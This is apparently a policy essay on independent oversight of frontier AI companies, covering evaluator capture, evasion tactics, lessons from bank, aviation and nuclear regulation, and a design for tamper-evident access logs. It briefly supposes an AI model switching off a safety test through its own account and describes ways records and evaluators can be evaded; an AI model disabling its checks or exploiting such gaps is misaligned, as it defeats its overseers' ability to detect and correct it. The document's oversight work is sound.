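Evidence that the public can't see should still go to someone with the power to act on it. Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so directors can learn things about an internal model that Transluce is not allowed to publish. They can also compare the complete findings with the published version and ask why OpenAI wanted each cut.

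A confidential report to the board has its own limits. Directors owe duties to the organization and may want to keep its bad news quiet. They may also lack the expertise to tell whether a technical redaction is justified. A regulator is more independent, but its copy of the report would be another target for thieves.

Anthropic is now having this argument with the British parliament. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the full METR assessment. White refused on December 4, saying the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this was a reason not to publish the material, but that it could still be shown to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

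Byrne is right that the two questions are separate, and White's letter covers only the one about publication. Anthropic could still object to trusting a committee of politicians with secrets that a reader can remember and repeat. But instead of sending a copy, it could let a few members read the report in a secure room with a technical adviser. Or the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, could read it and tell the committee whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions.

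## Preventing capture and evasion

An evaluator who works inside the company and has the right to publish can still fail because of capture or evasion. A captured evaluator sees a problem but treats it leniently. In evasion, the company keeps the problem where the evaluator won't look. Replacing a captured evaluator may help, but the new one will also miss hidden work. Broader access makes evasion harder, but it doesn't make a reluctant evaluator record what they found.

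The table shows how each failure might happen in the hypothetical thirty-person project.

| Failure | How it might happen | What others could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by pay | The evaluator wants another contract and calls the disabled test a minor fault | One company provides most of the evaluator's income |
| Capture by career prospects | The evaluator hopes to join the project | Evaluators often take jobs at the company |
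| Capture by friendship | The evaluator and the project lead settle the matter over lunch | Findings appear in early notes but never in a report |
| Capture by shared outlook | Everyone, including the evaluator, assumes the test was badly written | Reports repeat the company's assumptions without checking them |
| Moving work | The project restarts under a new name at a site the agreement doesn't cover | The listed projects don't account for all the computing power in use |
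| Flooding with documents | The engineer's note is one of 40,000 files that arrive on a Friday | Bulk deliveries have no index, and key items come near the deadline |
| Staged meetings | Managers decide on Monday and hold the discussion again on Tuesday for the evaluator | Meetings are short and nobody disagrees |
| Late notice | The evaluator hears of the model once it is already writing training code | Requests for review arrive after the decision has taken effect |

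All of these signs can have innocent explanations. An evaluator may drop a finding because an engineer showed that it was wrong, and a company hurrying to release a model may give late notice without meaning to hide anything. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and that the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week for a major release. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the short schedule gave testers less time to find faults.

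### Bank examiners in New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest US banks and had examiners working inside them before the 2008 financial crisis. The examiners could request records and question managers, but they did not stop the banks from taking the risks that led to the crisis. In 2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong.

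According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, Beim interviewed dozens of employees and concluded that the biggest obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often weakened findings to reach a consensus. ThinkAdvisor's *‘Regulatory Capture’ by Wall Street Caught on Tape?* (2014) adds that Beim linked capture to employees' hopes of well-paid jobs later. ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014) reports that officials asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture" from the report, though ICBA represents small banks, which have their own complaints about how regulators treat big ones.

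Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up. The experts the New York Fed then hired included Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs and concluded that it lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. Her boss repeatedly pressed her to back down. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. It said it dismissed her purely because of her performance, and it rejected the allegations about its supervision (Fortune, 2014). The recordings are good evidence that she was pressured, but they can't show why she was dismissed.

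Segarra had access to the bank, and her employer had strong legal powers, but she had no way to get her finding past her own managers. An AI evaluator's staff could face the same problem if their director wants to keep a good relationship with the company, so evaluators need to record dissent and let someone outside the team read it.

### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers appoint some of their own employees as representatives who check designs on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives while it was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. Boeing paid the representatives and controlled their careers, much as an AI company does with a safety liaison.

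Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor.

The representatives could see far more than the FAA could. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. At least four representatives knew about it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

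The case also involved evasion. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later made the software much more powerful. The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training said they did not. An AI company could similarly call a new training method a minor update, or tell one evaluator about a change that matters mainly to another.

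Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each representative and assign advisers whom representatives could talk to. AI companies could fairly easily adopt a similar arrangement, in which each safety liaison has a named contact on the outside evaluation team and the two speak every week, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A liaison who had doubts about the disabled test could then mention them without having to decide alone whether to make a formal report.

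### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear power plant. They can walk around most of the plant unescorted, attend meetings and read records of faults. They stay at a site for at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the reactor's lid. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressure.

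Signs of the leak had been appearing for years. Rust kept clogging the filters on radiation monitors, and photographs from 2000 showed reddish deposits on the lid. An NRC task force in 2002 and the Government Accountability Office in 2004 found that inspectors had known about several of these signs without recognizing what they meant. The inspectors had little training in this kind of corrosion. The NRC also considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so it gave the plant less scrutiny.

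The plant's operator misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. But the NRC could also have acted sooner. In late 2001, its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the operator's finances had strongly influenced this decision, a finding the agency's chairman disputed.

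Rotating inspectors probably wouldn't have helped at Davis-Besse, and it can do harm, because an inspector who arrived in 2001 wouldn't have seen the filters in 1999. The New York Fed had a similar problem at JPMorgan Chase, which lost more than $6 billion on one office's trades in 2012. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that examiners had identified risks in that office and planned to examine it but never did. It also found that the team had lost much of its knowledge of the bank in a 2011 reorganization.

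AI evaluators can rotate staff without losing so much experience. If a team of six replaces one person every four months, each person stays for two years and the team never loses more than a sixth of its members at once. The team should also keep a list of things it can't explain, such as a sudden drop in flagged reasoning or a monitor that needs repeated repairs. A newcomer can read the list on the first day and may see a connection the others missed.

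### The Gujarat audit experiment

These three cases show how oversight failed, but they can't show what would have happened under different rules. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence on that. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 factories. For two years, 240 factories carried on as before, while the other 233 had audits under new rules:

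- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technicians revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

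Some auditors worked for factories in both groups. They reported more truthfully under the new rules but kept their old habits at the other factories, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. The experiment can't show which changes mattered most, because the factories got them all at once.

Central payment would be the easiest part to apply to AI companies. Each company could pay into a fund according to how much computing power it uses for training, and an independent body would hire the evaluators. Companies would have no say over an individual evaluator's fee. The fund should also pay for the evaluators' use of AI models.

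Random assignment is harder because few people are qualified, and a company has to vet them before showing them secrets. But the company could vet a panel of, say, five organizations in advance, and the independent body could pick one at random for each assessment. If an assessment needed a rare skill, the body would pick only from the organizations that have that skill.

Re-checks would work well for capability tests and transcript reviews, because a second team can repeat the test or read a random sample of the same transcripts. They would work badly for judgments like METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's speedup comes from AI, since no instrument can measure the true figure. The best substitute is to give a second evaluator the same evidence, without the first one's conclusion, and publish both answers. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories for what the auditors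 reported. Honest reports on AI companies may have much less effect if nobody has to act on them.

### Gyges's case against METR

METR has the broadest known access to a frontier company of any evaluator, so its independence from Anthropic matters a lot. In September 2026, when Anthropic proposed METR as a possible embedded evaluator, Gyges (2026) said in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check.

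Gyges considers social ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants generally couldn't audit people they had lived with or dated.

Gyges also objects to METR's size and finances. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND program that got its money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

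Finally, Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank can't remove its supervisors, but METR's staff will know that Anthropic can remove them if they are too difficult.

METR has reasonable safeguards on cash funding. It says it has never taken funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier companies or at their direction. It names many of its donors and has a published conflict-of-interest policy that commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. But its donation rule covers companies' employees, not their investors. METR also acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens", which it uses for engineering and research as well as evaluations, so losing them would disrupt more than its work on one company.

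METR's reports are some evidence against capture, because a captured evaluator would probably have been kinder. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed that review but let METR publish it without redactions. Even so, METR has sometimes dropped minor, weakly supported criticisms of companies, and outsiders can't tell how often a friendlier relationship affects a close call.

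METR's dependence on access is clearer. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR model evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developers. The three produced without any company involvement all cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. None of the 15 reports, therefore, covers an American company's model without that company's cooperation.

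Gyges is also right about numbers, although METR's staff list, which includes 25 technical staff, is less discouraging than the essay implies. The six people at Anthropic are equivalent to about a quarter of them, and METR also has two assessments planned at OpenAI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people was enough to study one question in depth for the November assessment, but would be far too few to follow every project at Anthropic.

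A shared outlook between evaluators and AI companies is harder to judge. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long supported work on AI risk. People from this movement also work at AI companies, and their shared beliefs could make an evaluator too trusting, or more alarmed than the evidence warrants. Two groups with the same training and friends are also likely to overlook the same things. Adding a few people from aviation safety or accident investigation would help more than adding another evaluator from the same circle.

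Gyges goes too far in calling the proposal a malicious attempt to sabotage regulation, and the essay offers little evidence for that claim. METR is a useful source of information about Anthropic, and its record suggests that it will publish criticism. But it can't do the job of a bank supervisor, because it has too few people and no power to stay when Anthropic wants it to leave.

### Conflict rules and cooling-off periods

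Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its own arrangements don't fully meet that standard. It pays Accenture, which also has a business helping clients adopt Anthropic's models. METR uses those models for free, which is a form of operational dependence.

Paid evaluators can still limit the influence of money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair pay at market rates and rules out fees that depend on the result. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and bars staff from working on companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules remove the most obvious incentives to favor a company, but Apollo may still want that company to hire it again.

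Job offers are a bigger gap. The AEF-1 standard includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that this question does not cover people who have just left the company or are about to join it. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer no. METR disclosed the talks, according to Bak-Coleman, but disclosure only warns readers about the conflict. METR should have taken the evaluator off the assessment when the talks began, or asked Anthropic to postpone them.

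The scientific journal PNAS looks further back, treating competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can work for a bank they recently supervised. A one-year ban seems sensible for AI evaluators too, although it would make an already small profession less attractive. The central fund could pay evaluators during the ban if they turn down such a job. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include both conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

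The rules also need to cover ownership. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds. It bars control by the company under evaluation but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that a company might buy has a reason to please that company.

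### Detecting evasion

Conflict-of-interest rules can't stop a company from hiding work, so evaluators need independent ways to check what it shows them. The simplest is to compare the list of projects with the company's total use of computing power. If a company is running 100,000 AI chips and the listed projects account for 94,000, it still has to explain the other 6,000. This check might reveal the thirty-person project even if the company renamed it. It could still miss a very small project, whose computing use might be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations in the total.

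Evaluators can deal with flooding by asking for an index first and choosing what to read. To avoid staged meetings, they can pick which ones to attend at short notice and talk to staff alone afterwards. These private interviews are less useful under a term Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which bars Apollo from publishing information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to attest, so repeated refusals would be visible.

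To counter late notice, the agreement should start the evaluators' review period only when they have received everything they need. A company that delivers the last transcripts two weeks late then delays its own decision by two weeks.

### Officials have interests too

Having a government agency do the evaluating would solve the problem of revocable access, but officials may want things from AI companies that have nothing to do with safety. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry about secret loyalties, meaning training that makes a model covertly favor someone's interests. Executive agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to their own leaders.

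Those agencies also have plenty of leverage over AI companies. The Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The executive branch also controls export licenses for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company might try to please officials without being asked. Dillingham and colleagues therefore propose a technical team under Congress that would test the models the government uses and publish results where possible.

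Members of Congress have donors and local employers to think about, so this team could also be captured. But Congress and the executive branch often want different things, so a company would find it harder to satisfy both with the same favor, and each evaluator would have a reason to expose the other's failures.

### A checklist of remedies

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What could still go wrong |
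|---|---|---|
| Pay for evaluators and their model use from a central fund | Capture by pay | Companies lobby the people who run the fund |
| Draw evaluators at random from a vetted panel | Companies choosing lenient evaluators | The panel is too small |
| Ban job talks during an assessment and job moves for a year afterwards | Capture by career prospects | Good people avoid the profession |
| Disclose personal ties and four years of past work; exclude people with close ties | Capture by friendship | People leave out informal ties |
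| Replace team members one at a time | Capture by friendship | The team loses some knowledge |
| Ask a second team from another field to judge the same evidence | Capture by shared outlook | The second team misunderstands the technology |
| Keep draft findings and dissents for an outside reader | Managers softening their own staff's findings | Staff stop writing things down |
| Give each safety liaison an outside contact | Insiders keeping quiet under pressure | The company learns who spoke |
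| Pass on a running list of unexplained signs | Overseers failing to connect what they see | Nobody has time to follow them up |
| Compare listed projects with total computing use | Moving work | Small projects go unnoticed |
| Get an index and let evaluators choose the samples | Flooding with documents | The index is incomplete |
| Let evaluators choose meetings and interview staff alone | Staged meetings | Managers make decisions in private chats |
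| Start the review period once evaluators have everything | Late notice | The two sides disagree about what "everything" includes |
| Have separate evaluators answer to Congress and the executive branch | Officials favoring their own interests | Both want the same thing |

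## Keeping access logs that cannot be quietly altered

Many of the checks in the previous section rely on the company's own records. If an evaluator asks who opened a checkpoint last Tuesday, the answer comes from a log that the company's staff keep and can usually edit. RAND includes access logs in the lowest of its five security levels, so any frontier company should already have them. To be useful to an overseer, a log must also be tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect when someone inside the company changes or deletes an entry.

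### What to record

The log should concentrate on events that could let someone steal a model or change what it learns.

| Event | Why an overseer would want to know |
|---|---|
| Someone reads weights | A thief has to read the file before taking it |
| Someone copies or moves weights | The new location may have weaker protection |
| Someone changes permissions | An insider can grant access, use it and remove it the same day |
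| Someone uses emergency access | It bypasses the usual approval so that staff can fix urgent faults |
| Someone starts a training run | Overseers may not know that the model exists |
| Someone alters a training run | New data, rewards or tests can change what the model learns |
| Someone reads or reconfigures the log | The log would help a thief plan |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also proposes logging approvals, waivers and release decisions, with the reasons for them. Those fit better in a separate record of training and deployment decisions, and each entry in the access log can refer to the decision that authorized the access.

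*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that guides to audit logging usually require, and notes that software should write the entry when the event happens, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later. For an AI company, one entry might contain:

- Entry number and time: 4,018,227, at 02:13:08 on October 14
- Account: automated agent 88, acting for engineer 0417
- Action: copied 1.02 TB
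- Object: checkpoint 31 of project K, with its fingerprint
- Destination: cluster B
- Approval: engineer 0093, with a digital signature that covers this action only
- Result: allowed under version 12 of the access rules
- Stated reason: restart after a hardware fault

The account field has to separate people from AI agents, because agents now do much of the work. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system built for AI agents that also records who delegated each task and how much authority the agent was given. Without these records, an engineer could blame an agent for a copy that the engineer had ordered, or an agent could exceed its instructions under the engineer's name.

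### Why an ordinary log fails

An ordinary log is a file or database to which software adds lines. The company can stop most employees from editing it, but at least one administrator needs enough control to maintain the server. An administrator who copied a checkpoint could then delete the line recording it, and the log would look as if nobody had made the copy. Changing "copied" to "read" would also hide the copy, without leaving a gap if the lines are numbered.

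Cutting the number of administrators helps, but it can't solve the problem, because the people who control the log often have access to the weights too. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assumed that the log's keeper is completely untrustworthy. Because preventing tampering is impractical when someone has custody of the records, they looked for a way to make the keeper repeatedly prove to others that old entries were still there and unchanged.

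### Building the log step by step

#### A hash and a chain

A cryptographic hash function, written H, turns any input into a short code, typically 32 bytes long. The fingerprints used earlier to compare weight files are hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Storing each entry's hash beside it would achieve little, because an administrator who edits the entry can recalculate the hash. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before:

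h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

The symbol || means joining two pieces of data end to end. Since h_4 depends on h_3, which depends on h_2, the latest hash, called the head, depends on every entry so far. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to work by Haber and Stornetta on proving when a document existed.

A four-entry log shows how altering one entry affects the rest of the chain. Each entry has a two-digit code, and the "hash" of two numbers a and b is the last two digits of 7a + 3b, with the chain starting from 0. This hash keeps the arithmetic simple, but anyone could forge it. The administrator changes "copies" to "reads" in the second entry, which changes its code from 45 to 15.

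| Entry | Original code | Original hash | Altered code | Altered hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer A reads checkpoint 31 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 2. Engineer B copies checkpoint 31 | 45 | 87 | 15 | 97 |
| 3. Engineer C gets permission to train | 30 | 99 | 30 | 69 |
| 4. Engineer C starts a training run | 80 | 33 | 80 | 23 |

For the second entry, 7 × 36 + 3 × 45 = 387, so the original hash is 87. If the administrator changes the entry but leaves the hashes alone, anyone who recalculates the hash gets 97 instead of 87. A careful administrator would also recalculate that hash and all the later ones, making the log consistent again. Only someone who had written down the original head, 33, could then detect the change.

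Someone outside the administrator's control therefore has to hold the head. They also need the number of entries because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the administrator deletes the fourth entry, the first three still form a valid log with the head 99.

#### A tree

A hash chain is slow to check because an auditor has to work through everything logged since an old entry to confirm that the entry belongs to the current head. Crosby and Wallach calculated that in a log of 80 million events this would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB of data.

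A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. The root then serves as the log's head. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the formulas:

entry hash = H(0x00 || entry)

parent hash = H(0x01 || left || right)

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. In the simplified arithmetic, which ignores the prefixes, an entry's hash is the last two digits of 3 times its code, and a parent's is the last two digits of 7 × left + 3 × right. The original log gives this tree:

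```
              49
           /      \
         57        50
        /  \      /  \
      36    35  90    40
entry  1     2   3     4
```

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the company shows the auditor that entry and two hashes, 36 and 50. The auditor computes the entry's hash, 35, combines it with 36 to get 57, and combines 57 with 50 to get 49, which matches the root the auditor already holds. The altered entry would lead to 45, then 87, then 59, which doesn't match. The auditor never sees the other three entries, so the company can prove a fact about one project without revealing the rest.

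The tree also lets the company prove that earlier entries have not changed. Suppose the auditor saved the root, 57, when the log had only two entries. The company now sends the number 50, and the auditor combines it with 57 to get the current root, 49. With a real hash, this match would show that the first two entries are unchanged, because an administrator who had altered the second entry could not find any value that combined with the old root to give the new one.

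Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof that an entry is present. Ten million entries fit in a tree with 24 levels above the entries, since 2^24 is about 16.8 million. A proof then needs 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes. Proving that no earlier entry has changed takes at most 25 hashes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype, which handled 80 million events, produced proofs of about 3 KB.

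#### Witnesses

In the remaining step, the company signs a statement of the log's current root, the number of entries and the time, called a head, and sends it to several outside organizations called witnesses. It does this at regular intervals. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new head only after checking a proof that it is consistent with the heads the witness signed before. An administrator who rewrites last month's entries therefore cannot get a witness to sign the resulting head.

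Being a witness takes very little work. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public directory of encryption keys whose log needs signatures from two of three witnesses, which adds less than a second to each update. A witness stores only the latest head and never sees the entries, so it could leak only how many events the company logs and when. An AI company could use an outside evaluator, an accounting firm and a government testing institute as its witnesses.

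Certificate Transparency already uses Merkle trees to record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). Website owners can search its logs for certificates that someone else has obtained in their name.

### Tests of a 2026 system

Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time to a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. They tried four kinds of tampering, each at ten places in the log, and recorded how often their software detected the tampering. They published the heads on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, though an AI company might use witnesses instead.

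| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | With heads published outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not reveal changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. The second version could not be detected until the heads were stored externally, because each version was internally consistent.

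These rates follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the software has no obvious bugs. The time and storage measurements are more informative. The full system took about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event, so 10 million entries would need about eight minutes of computing and 5 GB of storage. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, checked a chain of 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds, which suggests that checking 10 million would take about two minutes. A company can't reasonably refuse to keep such a log because of the expense.

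Recording changes inside a training run adds somewhat more overhead. In *AuditableLLM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept a chained record of every update to a model, which slowed training by 5.7 percent. Others could verify the record without access to the model's internals. But the researchers trained small add-ons to existing models on a set of movie ratings, so their result gives little idea of how much a frontier run would slow down.

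The company also has to choose how often to publish a head. Anyone who takes over the logging server can rewrite whatever the company has logged since the last head. Bindschaedler and colleagues published a head every 100 events, which leaves 100 seconds between heads if one event happens each second. Access to weights should be much rarer than that, so the company could send the witnesses a head after every entry.

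### What the mathematics does not cover

Hashes protect an entry only after software has written it and a witness has signed a head that includes it. An overseer needs other ways to deal with events that nobody logged, entries that were false from the start, different versions of the log shown to different readers, and stolen keys.

#### Events that never reached the log

Some log entries go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* found that when two programs wrote to the same log at once, 9.66 percent of the records disappeared without any error message. With eight programs, the loss rose to 31.32 percent, also without an error message. Letting only one program number and write entries prevents this, and each system that reports an event can ask for proof that its entry was recorded. Other events are missing because the logging was never set up to cover them.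 An outside review in 2026 found that one AI company's monitoring did not cover some of its training runs.

The strongest remedy is to refuse any access that hasn't been logged. Laurie and colleagues describe the same aim for website certificates, where issuers would have to log every certificate because browsers would reject any that weren't in a log. An AI company could keep its weights encrypted and release the key only to software that presents proof of a log entry. A log failure would then lock everyone out, so the company would need an emergency route, such as two people opening a sealed device, and would need to record that access as soon as the log was running again.

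This works only for weights behind the lock. For anything else, the overseer needs an independent record to compare with the log. Storage servers can count every file they send, and network equipment can measure the data leaving a cluster. A different team should run these systems, since an administrator who controls both records could delete the same event from each.

The overseer should draw the sample from the independent record and then look for each item in the access log. A sample from the log itself could never include a missing entry. If a fraction p of accesses is missing and the overseer checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

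1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1 percent missing and 300 checks, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

A careful thief might leave only one gap in millions of entries, which sampling would almost certainly miss, so software should compare the two records in full every day. Sampling is more useful for questions that need human judgment, such as whether an engineer was restarting a run after a hardware fault. Neither method would reveal a forgotten copy of the weights on a server that both records leave out, so the company should also search its storage for files of the right size.

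#### False entries

A hash chain cannot detect a record that was false when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied the programs that run AI agents and also write the records of what the agents did. They modified one such program so that it omitted the model's reply from 14 records and added an invented sentence to another 14. The program's own hash chain verified all 28 records.

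They then tested a remedy, which was to keep a second record, outside the program, of what passed between the program and the model. Comparing this record with the program's own revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. AI models that read only the program's record did much worse. The most reliable of them noticed about half of the alterations, which had been designed to be hard to spot. The second record also exposed an ordinary bug in one widely used program, which had dropped some of the model's replies in 19 of 28 runs.

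These were small coding tasks, but the result should carry over to access logs, where a second record is easier to obtain because storage servers already track what they send. The second record is especially important if the company's AI agents can edit the logging software. A model that might misbehave should be able to write to either record only through its own logged actions.

Some log fields can't be checked against a second record. An engineer can type any reason for copying a checkpoint, and a rushed colleague can approve it. The company can fill in most fields automatically, and someone can question the engineer and the approver separately about a few entries.

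#### Different versions for different readers

A company could keep two internally consistent logs and show one to its board and the other to an evaluator. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that Certificate Transparency's auditing doesn't rule this out. Witnesses make this much harder. If every head needs signatures from two of three witnesses, any two versions must share at least one witness, so the company would need a witness willing to sign both.

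If three signatures out of ten were enough, the company could get each version of the log signed by a different set of honest witnesses. Valsorda notes that in such a case auditors need to see signatures from at least eight of the ten. Directors and evaluators should also compare the log heads they have received, which takes a minute and requires no trust in the witnesses.

#### Stolen keys

Someone who steals the key that signs the log's heads can add false entries but can't rewrite old ones that the witnesses have already covered. If a thief uses an employee's key, the log records the employee instead of the thief. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that once an intruder fully controls the logging machine, nobody can trust its new entries.

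The company can store keys in hardware that signs without revealing them and require a second person's signature to copy weights. After any suspected break-in, it should replace the keys and treat entries since the last trusted head as unconfirmed until someone has compared them with the independent record. The company can also send each employee a monthly list of the accesses under their name, so that they can report any they didn't make, such as one logged while they were asleep.

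### How directors use the log

Tampering remains hidden if nobody checks the log, as both Crosby and Wallach and Valsorda stress. Directors can't read millions of entries, but they can read a one-page summary of the exceptions. An invented month might look like this:

| Item | Count | What a director might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Accesses to weights | 214,000 | Why were there only 150,000 last month? |
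| Uses of emergency access | 6, of which 1 has had no review | Who used it, and why has nobody looked into it? |
| Copies to a new location | 2 | Does the new location have the same protection? |
| Permissions granted and removed within a day | 3 | What did those people do in between? |
| Training runs that match no listed project | 1 | What is it, and do the safety staff know? |
| Accesses in the storage record but not in the log | 4 | Was it a software fault, and what did the four people take? |
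| Heads that a witness refused to sign | 0 | – |

In the hypothetical thirty-person project, the board would have learned from the fifth line that an unlisted model existed. The log would also record the colleague's repair of the disabled test, because the repair altered a training run. If the model had switched off the test through its own account, the log would record that too.

Whoever prepares the summary could leave out an embarrassing line. To prevent this, Crosby and Wallach propose that software mark certain entries as important when it writes them and include the marks in the tree's hashes. The company can then list all the marked entries and prove that the list is complete. The proof covers only the entries that the rules mark, and the company has to decide on the types of mark when it creates the log. The board should therefore approve the marking rules at the start, and managers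 should not be able to change them alone.

The board's technical reader, an independent adviser, should have direct access to the log and check the summary against it. Directors can also add spot checks. Each quarter, a director could use a random-number generator to pick five entries, and the reader would obtain the proof for each, find the approval and speak to the person involved. The reader could also have someone copy a harmless dummy file in a way that breaks the rules. If the copy doesn't appear in the next summary, the directors will know that the reporting has failed.

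A refused signature is serious but doesn't prove wrongdoing, since an engineer who restores the log from an old backup would also cause one. The company should have to tell the board within a day and use its other records to explain the mismatch, because the hashes can show that something changed but not what was there before.

#### Protecting staff and the log itself

A complete access log also records when people work, what they work on and who approves their requests. Open Security Architecture, a catalogue of security controls, warns that even patterns in when someone uses a system can identify them. Employees who expect managers to judge them by the log may avoid legitimate work that it would show, such as examining a model that worries them. The company should use the log only for security and oversight, and show directors code numbers instead of names unless they have a reason to ask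 for a name.

An ordinary hash would not hide the names, because anyone with a staff list could hash every name on it and look for matches. Valsorda solves a similar problem for email addresses with a kind of hash that requires a secret key to compute. This also helps with deletion. Nobody can remove an entry without breaking the log, but when the company no longer needs to know whose entries they are, it can destroy the information that links the hashes to people.

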